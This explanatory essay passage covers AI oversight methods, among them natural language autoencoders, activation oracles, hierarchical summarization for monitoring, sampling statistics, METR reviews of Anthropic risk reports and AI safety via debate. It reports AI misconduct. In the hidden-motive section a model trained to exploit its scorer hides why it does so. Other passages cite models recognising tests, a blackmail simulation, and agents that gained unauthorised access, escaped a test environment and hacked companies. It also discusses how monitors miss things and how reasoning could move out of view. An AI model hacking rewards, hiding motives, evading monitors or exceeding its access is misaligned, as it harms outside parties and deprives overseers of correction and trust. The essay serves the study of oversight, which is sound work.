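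This would mean that two-sided explanations help most when people have some relevant knowledge but not enough to solve the problem, and the study offers some support for that. On questions that participants thought they might solve with more time, they judged 64.0 per cent of answers correctly with two-sided explanations, 51.8 per cent with summaries and 47.4 per cent with the answer alone. When they had no idea how to solve the question, they judged about 57 per cent correctly with either two-sided explanations or summaries. As an earlier section described, people reporting illegal online content also judged more accurately, but more slowly, with evidence on both sides.

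However, half of the answers in the study were wrong, which made doubt more useful than it usually is. If a chatbot were right 90 times out of 100, and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the study, they would catch 5.3 of the ten errors with two-sided explanations and reject 29 right answers. With the full trace, they would catch 4.6 errors and reject 22.5 right answers. Compared with the full trace, two-sided explanations would therefore lead people to reject about nine more right answers for each additional error they caught. That may be worthwhile for a question about a drug dose, where a rejection only means asking a pharmacist, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

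The objections also have to be good. A model that argues against every answer has to find fault with correct answers too, and a reader who cannot tell a real fault from an invented one is no better off. Having a second AI answer the objections might help, and a later section considers experiments in which two AIs debate. A chatbot could also give the case against its answer only on request, but users would have to doubt the answer before asking, and people in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment believed they had solved about eight problems when they had solved six.

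## Translating a model's internal states into prose

A summary of a reasoning trace cannot reveal a computation that the network never put into words. But researchers can record the activations from that computation, and in May 2026 Anthropic published a method for translating them into English. April's manager could use such a translation to look for the employment gap even if the trace left it out. However, nobody can read the activations themselves, so a fluent, made-up translation may look just like a good one.

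### From numbers to words and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal states into prose. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code, then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a passage of English.

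An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser takes the activation from one layer at one token and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only those passages and turns them back into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error of this round trip:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ], where z is a text that AV writes about h

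Here h is the original activation, AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. The double bars stand for the distance between the original and reconstructed activations, and E is the average over many activations and texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kinds of text that led to small errors.

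Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. If that error were 0.50 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A copy of the model that hasn't been trained for this task writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by showing Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking it to summarize what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these summaries, which gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training to reduce the reconstruction error raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

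### Why a false text can score well

The formula for L doesn't measure whether the text is true or even in English, so the two copies could score perfectly using a private code that no person could read. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style prevent this. Paraphrasing the finished texts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the Claude NLAs probably don't depend much on a private code.

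A translation into plain English can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a text which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second could be wrong without making the reconstruction any worse. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description can pick out the right person without establishing what that person did. A translation that mentions April's gap might likewise identify the activation correctly, but the score doesn't test whether the gap lowered her rank.

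*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an NLA can score well even when almost all of its claims are false. The researchers trained an NLA for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained in the normal way. Only 0.7 per cent of its claims were true of the text, but the figure for the normal NLA was also low, at 7.6 per cent. The false summaries usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of what it needed.

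### English questions and Russian answers

Even an unreliable translation can help researchers decide where to look. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but that word doesn't seem to have caused the switch. The NLA's translations mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

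The researchers then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the translations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have learned to search English prompts for signs that the user was a native speaker of another language. It could have learned this from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers found such examples in the training data.

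The translations did not prove this explanation, and retraining the model without the faulty examples would test it more directly. But the translations raised a question that nobody had thought to ask, and people could answer it by reading ordinary text.

### What can confirm a translation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings in several ways, none of which relied on the reconstruction score.

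| What the translations suggested | How the researchers checked it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The model took an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker | They searched the training data | English prompts paired with untranslated answers |
| The model reported 491, an answer it had worked out earlier, and ignored a rigged tool that returned 492 | They traced which internal features influenced the answer | The earlier answer had more influence than the tool's |
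| The model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" | They edited the translation and altered the activation to match | The rhyme changed about half the time |
| The model recognised that it was in a test | They made the prompts more realistic | Signs of recognition became rarer or stayed the same |

The rhyme is an example of a causal test. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The translation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

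h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though some of its lines were clumsy. The internal state therefore influences the rhyme. However, adding numbers associated with mice might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had no plan.

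Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translation and altered the activation to match, odd numbers became much more common. They took this as evidence that the translation had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld object that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency to produce a certain output. For many purposes, an overseer does not need to know which is right, because the reward affected the answer either way. The distinction matters more when an overseer suspects deception, which depends on what the model was trying to do. The effect was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

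It is harder to check whether a model has recognised a test, because there is no record of the truth to compare against. Anthropic's researchers instead predicted when signs of this recognition should become more or less common in the translations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known programming test, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the figure was 16 per cent, although Claude never mentioned a test in its own text. These results show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model could be reacting to artificial-looking prompts without any thought about being in a test.

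A translation that contains no such signs is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing. In a simulation that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude's own text showed awareness of the test more often than the translations did, apparently because the researchers had translated only 50 tokens from each response, which could run to thousands. Translating every token would take a lot of computation, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, or about five million for a 10,000-token transcript.

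Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since claims that recur are more often true. This is useful, but the translations are not independent. They come from the same verbaliser and from similar activations, so a bias in the verbaliser could recur too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers some reassurance. It ended every initial summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the NLA dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. This was presumably because the sentence took up space without helping the reconstruction, so a bias that did help might survive.

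Šekrst and Geld's most serious objection is that independent checks are missing where people need them most, such as when a model hides a goal that nobody planted. This is only partly right, because a developer can test a translation in any model it runs by editing the translation and altering the activation, as Šekrst and Geld recommend. But the test shows only what happens in the situations the developer tries, and a hidden goal may affect behaviour in others.

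### How much the translations invent

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of confabulation. The source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The translation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave that name as Kristopher Ellis and added two more wrong surnames.

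Translations are generally more accurate about themes than about details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the source text supported 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent of claims about named people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about other details. At those rates, a translation with one claim about a theme, two about names and two about other details would contain, on average, fewer than two supported claims out of five. A manager reading one might correctly learn that the model was representing April's work history, but also read the false claim that she had been dismissed.

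The open models do worse. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of their claims. But a second AI that read only the translation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time, so the translations were still informative. The error rate may also overstate the problem, because a correct statement about what the model plans to write next, such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line, would count as unsupported by the text so far.

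Better reconstruction did not reduce confabulation in two studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that confabulation stayed roughly constant during training, even though deleting true claims from a translation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They slowed the rise by rewarding the verbaliser for texts that narrowed down the range of possible activations.

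An overseer needs a translation that helps to tell a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the reconstructor as a stand-in for a person, though unlike a person it could compare each account with the real activation. The reconstructor picked the right account over an account of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the two accounts differed in only one false claim, it picked the right one 60.2 per cent of the time, which could be chance, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. But Denamganaï treated the NLA's own text as the true account. If that text already contained false claims, as the error rates above suggest, the reconstructor had less reason to pick it, so the test may have been too harsh.

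Researchers disagree about how much the details matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and detected an effect for only about 2 per cent of them, though the test was insensitive and probably missed some. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that, in another model, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once lowered the FVE by 0.22, while replacing the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.07. The findings are compatible if each detail contributes a little. Swapping a whole set of names can also change the apparent subject, as when "Bing Maps" becomes "Stripe Payment". A wrong name may therefore help the reconstructor by suggesting roughly the right kind of text.

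The same experiment points to a partial remedy. When the author added a reward for names and numbers that appeared in the source text, the share that did so rose from 12 to 42 per cent, and reconstruction did not get worse. But this works only for claims that someone can look up, and does not reward accuracy about why a model gave April a low rank.

### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs could help find a motive that researchers had planted and therefore already knew. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the model that scored its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that this would raise its score, and it had also learned to conceal the reason. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind such habits.

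Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA helped the auditor connect the habits to a common cause but did not help it find significantly more of them.

Two features of the test may have made the NLA look better than it would in practice. The researchers had changed the marking scheme because they thought it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They also knew from earlier work which layer to examine. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the scoring model behind them. Someone auditing a model with an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose.

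### Asking questions of an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. April's manager could ask one directly whether the gap had affected her score. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about the instructions a model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict the words before or after an activation.

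The oracles could sometimes recover information that appeared nowhere in the text. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, it identified hidden instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52. It matched or beat all other methods on three of four tasks.

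However, a question gives the oracle a cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by ten percentage points, and that oracles confidently made up reasons to fit the question. An unprompted claim from an NLA is therefore better evidence. If someone had asked an oracle whether Claude had inferred that the user was Russian, the oracle might have answered yes only because the question suggested it.

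*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text alone. In April's case, it could recover the dates on her résumé and infer that the gap had counted against her. That answer would be right, but the oracle would have given the same one if the gap had not affected the model's decision. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what a reader could learn from the input.

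*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is not reliable evidence that it is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to verify.

The most direct test for oversight is whether these tools help people or AI agents predict what would change a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave an AI agent examples of ordinary model behaviour and asked it to predict the effect of altering the prompt. Oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders, which also read activations, did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted traits. An overseer with a question about one decision should therefore start by rerunning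 the model with a changed input, if that is possible. A translation is more useful when the overseer does not know what to change.

### When models reason without writing

Translations of activations would become more important if models did more of their reasoning without text. Standard models need to write out long calculations because they run through their layers only once per token. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, quoting TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which loosens this constraint. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) describes the technique as looping an interim result back through the network several times before the model produces a token.

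Suppose a network has 100 layers and a problem requires 12,000 successive layer calculations. Normally the network would have to write 120 tokens. If it ran through its layers eight times per token, it could write as few as 15. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, it might carry out all three divisions internally and write only the answer, 21, leaving a reader no steps to check.

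Astra's use of the technique is reportedly limited. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but worried that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of loops later. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that models might eventually do almost all of their reasoning out of sight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had worked to preserve and use the ability to monitor reasoning traces since its first reasoning models, and that this remained a core research goal.

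Traces were already an imperfect safeguard, since a monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation missed more violations when it read them. But losing the trace would also make translations harder to check, because people catch an NLA's false claims most easily by comparing them with the text, and there would be less text to compare. Developers could still record activations during each loop, but they would have more of them to translate. They would also have to show that a translator worked on looped calculations, since the tests above covered Claude and open models, not Astra.

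### Accountability for reasoning nobody can read

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI whose reasoning people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinise. They cite several incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies.

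Logs may be enough to show what an agent did in such a case. The remedy also depends on why it acted, because a misunderstood instruction needs a different correction from a goal that the developer instilled by accident. A readable trace gives investigators some evidence of the reason, even if it is incomplete. Without one, they might have to rely on translations of activations, which currently get most details wrong. The developer would probably also control both the model and the translator, so it would be supplying the main evidence about its own conduct. The stockyard agents in Kansas City made a similar objection when the Secretary of Agriculture adopted findings written by the bureau that had argued against them.

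Legal responsibility does not have to depend on any of this, since lawmakers could make companies liable for whatever damage their agents cause. But a company would still need to find the cause of the damage to correct the model, and a regulator would need evidence that the correction had worked. O'Keefe and Winter's argument therefore better supports the need to investigate and correct AI systems than the claim that nobody could be held liable for them.

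## Supervising long work through summaries of summaries

Even if an AI writes out every step of its work in plain English, there may be too much for anyone to read. Software agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and editing files, produce records faster than people can review them. One solution is to have a model summarise the record in parts, then summarise those summaries, and so on until the result is short enough to read. But each round can lose or distort information, and the overseer sees only the final summary.

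### Judging a book without reading it

The method goes back to an experiment at OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to train a model on work that people don't have time to judge. They chose novels averaging more than 100,000 words.

A program cut each book into passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries, typically ten to thirteen at a time, and the model summarised the result, until one summary of the whole book remained. To train the model, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two that the model had written. They compared each summary only with the text it summarised, so someone judging the final summary read the previous set of summaries instead of the book. Having people read whole books would have made each judgment more than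 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had never seen. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15 per cent scored 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level because errors accumulated from one level to the next, so people who judged only one level at a time would have overrated the result.

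A model's mistake in summarizing *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error can get past a judge who reads only summaries. A man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A judge one level up, checking a summary that mentioned a proposal, would have found that it matched the lower-level summary it was based on.

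Someone who doubts a statement in a summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage, but an omission leaves them no statement to trace. For example, the model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir begins with his election in 2008 and skips his childhood, his marriage and his years in the Senate, all of which the best human summary covers.

Wu and colleagues also worried about detective stories, in which the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end. Agents' records can have the same structure. For example, a password that an agent copied in the morning may seem trivial until the agent uses it in the afternoon to enter another company's computer.

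### Watching for misuse of Claude

Anthropic adapted the method to monitor its customers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company looks for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A single click on an advertisement is harmless, but thousands of clicks may defraud the advertiser, and a filter that examines one interaction at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

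The system therefore condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. It then combines these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on what that user is doing. The report describes possible harms and cites typical interactions for a human reviewer to look up. The system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned.

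Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the second level, where quality is harder to measure. At that level, reviewers read the report first and, if they agreed that it suggested a violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is a good way to catch false accusations, but it can't reveal a violation that the report missed, because nobody opens the interactions behind a report that suggests no violation.

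### How much survives three levels

Suppose there are three levels of summaries, and each keeps 90 per cent of the important facts from the level below. The share that reaches the overseer is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73 per cent. To deliver 90 per cent, each level would have to keep 96.5 per cent. That is demanding, because Wu and colleagues' model shortened the text by a factor of five to ten each time. Three rounds at that rate reduce 100,000 words to between 100 and 800.

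The calculation assumes that every fact has the same chance of surviving at every level. In practice, prominent facts probably survive each time and odd details disappear early, so an overseer may get more than 73 per cent of the facts and still miss the strange one that matters. A fact that appears in two places is more likely to survive. If each mention has an independent 73 per cent chance of reaching the top, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one does. Fraud that takes thousands of clicks is therefore easier to catch this way than the theft of one password. The calculation also leaves out false statements that a summary adds, such as the marriage proposal.

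### What developers read and what they skip

Programmers who use AI agents can open the original work and have the skill to judge it, so they should find oversight easier than most people do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw their agents.

They did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Watching seemed unnecessary because small tasks finished quickly. Correcting an agent midway could also be futile, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

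After the agent finished, developers relied on four shortcuts. Suppose the company that ranked April asks an agent to remove the penalty for employment gaps from its hiring software. The table shows how each shortcut could let a mistake through.

| Shortcut | What the developer sees | What the developer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a record of the work | The plan says to delete the penalty | The agent deleted it in one file but not in another |
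| Treat passing tests as proof | A test applicant with a fourteen-month gap loses no points | Applicants with gaps of over two years still lose points |
| Skim the output and the agent's summary | A tidy list of changes | An unrelated change that the list omits |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Reasonable-looking code in a language the developer doesn't know | A mistake that an expert would recognise |

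Tests are the best of these shortcuts because they run the software and don't depend on the agent's account of it. One developer suggested that people could stop reading code if the tests captured everything they wanted. But someone would have to check that the tests did, and agents often write the tests too. Skimming is weaker. One developer checked that an agent's work matched the reasons it gave, which shows only that the agent was consistent. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, though both agents can miss the same problem.

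One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly what the code did. Others let agents run freely when building a prototype to throw away, which is sensible if mistakes there do little harm. Full review takes a lot of work, partly because an agent that fixes one fault may change something else, so developers felt they had to reread everything after each correction.

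The interviews show which shortcuts developers use but not how many errors get past them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now work on much longer tasks, for which a quick look is probably less adequate.

### Whether agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents ask for permission so often, and nearly always for something harmless, that users stop reading what they approve. The agents also do the work that used to keep users' skills fresh, so users are less able to step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals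 could teach future agents that bad actions are acceptable.

The claim about attention is plausible and fits the flight simulation in which students relied on a computer aid over their gauges. The claim about lost skills has weaker support, since it relies on studies of other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, rather than studies of people who have supervised agents for years.

Mitchell and colleagues rely on users' own reports and earlier research, not on counts of how often people approve or interrupt agents. Approval rates alone would not show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those ten and a careless user who refuses ten at random both approve 99 per cent, but the careless user will probably approve all the dangerous ones. To tell them apart, a company could plant requests that look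 dangerous but do nothing, and count how many each user refuses in the first hour and in the fifth.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include deliberate pauses at important moments, rotating reviewers, and ways to keep people's skills in use. Pauses will work only if they are rare, because otherwise people will click through them as they do other requests. Before an agent starts, a developer can also forbid it to delete customer records, so that the developer has one less thing to notice when tired.

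### Reasons that someone can test

A better summary could also make each check more useful. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of an agent that finds two conflicting versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. A supervisor can't tell from the wording whether this is an honest account or the kind of sentence that stops them from asking questions.

Suppose the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. A supervisor can open the older version to check. The reason also implies that the agent would have chosen differently without that reference, so the supervisor could remove it and run the agent again to see whether it does. Such a test can expose an invented reason, but it is only possible if the agent reports its reasons.

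This matters most when agents supervise other agents. Each agent may learn what the one above it tends to approve instead of what the task requires, and according to Lumbroso the errors then compound without anyone noticing. If an agent gives the evidence for a reason along with it, a person at the top can check the reason without trusting every agent in between. Lumbroso also wants each report of finished work to list what the agent did not verify.

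His evidence is three episodes from his own work, which he presents as illustrations, not as proof that the method catches more errors. Recording a reason for every choice also gives people more to read, and they will still have to decide which reports to check.

### How many summaries to check

A spot check compares a random sample of summaries with the original material. If a share p of the summaries is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one bad summary is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance when 1 per cent are bad, a reviewer needs

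n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

and so has to check 299. At ten minutes each, that takes about 50 hours.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer samples at random from a much larger collection, and that bad summaries don't cluster in a way that makes the draws dependent. Most importantly, it assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad summary when comparing it with the original. A reviewer who recognises only half of the bad summaries needs to check about twice as many summaries.

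| Share of summaries that are bad | Checks needed if the reviewer recognises all bad ones | Checks needed if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Random checks therefore work well for estimating how reliable a summarising system is, but they are likely to miss a rare disaster. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 299 summaries, up to 1 per cent could still be bad, which would be 10,000 in a million. If 1 per cent are bad, a sample of that size will contain about three real faults, and a reviewer who wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good summaries will also raise about 15 false alarms.

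A reviewer who checks a top-level summary only against the level below repeats the mistake in the *Pride and Prejudice* example. A better way to find omissions is to pick important events at random from the original record and check whether they appear in the top-level summary.

Checking a sample of records cannot reveal problems in records that were left out of the collection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of Claude's hacking ability in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had an AI agent scan about 141,000 transcripts for affected tests, and it found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed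 the omission only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. Checking 299 of the 141,000 transcripts, or even all of them, would not have revealed the fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and judged only the same four incidents to be serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

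### One level below the public report

People outside an AI company depend on what it publishes about its own monitoring. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The report condenses a large body of tests and monitoring results, and the public version omits some passages.

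Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

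Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more serious as models improved, because the company would have to rely more on its monitoring. The withheld passages also differ from the unread part of a spot check, which probably resembles what the reviewer read because the sample was random. The company chose what to withhold, so even if it had good reasons, such as not helping people evade its monitoring, outsiders can't assume that the withheld passages resemble the published ones.

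METR's reviewers were still reading a summary. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, which was one level closer to the underlying records, but the reviewers did not see the records themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Seeing withheld material does not always change reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, saw five passages withheld from the public. They agreed that the risk from an earlier model was very low, although they found several of the supporting claims weak. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. The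 reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

When METR gets deeper access, everyone else has to rely on METR's account. Anthropic also redacted much of a related METR study on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too. For the November review, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell which conclusions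 they have to take on trust.

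## Judging between two AI debaters

Outsiders who read a company's report on its own models depend on the company to mention what went wrong. A second party that knew as much as the company and had a reason to find fault could point out what the report omits. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes overseeing AI this way. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each tries to expose the other's errors, and a person who knows less than either system decides who wins. Irving and colleagues meant this mainly as a training method. If developers reward the winner, the systems should learn to give answers that hold up under an opponent's criticism, and can later answer without a debate.

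### How a dispute narrows to one fact

Both debaters state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Each debater attacks only the point where the opponent seems most clearly wrong, and the opponent has to defend that point.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are between 1 and 100. The judge can add and check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check a hundred. Alice says 26, and Bob knows the answer is 25. The rules require Alice to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on.

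| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob. This took six additions and one test of a single number. For a range of a million numbers, about 20 splits would be enough.

Practical disputes can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI has written a large piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer cites the documentation of a software library the function uses, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company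 has installed, but must be able to see that fact directly. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues also proved how much such a judge could decide in principle. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, an algorithm that takes n² steps for a question of n symbols runs in polynomial time and needs 10,000 steps for 100 symbols, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps is too slow to qualify and needs about 10³⁰.

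PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfectly played debates always give the right answer. If q is the question, x₀, x₁ and so on are the debaters' statements, and H is the judge's ruling, the answer is yes exactly when

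∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge rules for her. With only one adviser, the same judge could decide only questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate, because the number of places to look grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

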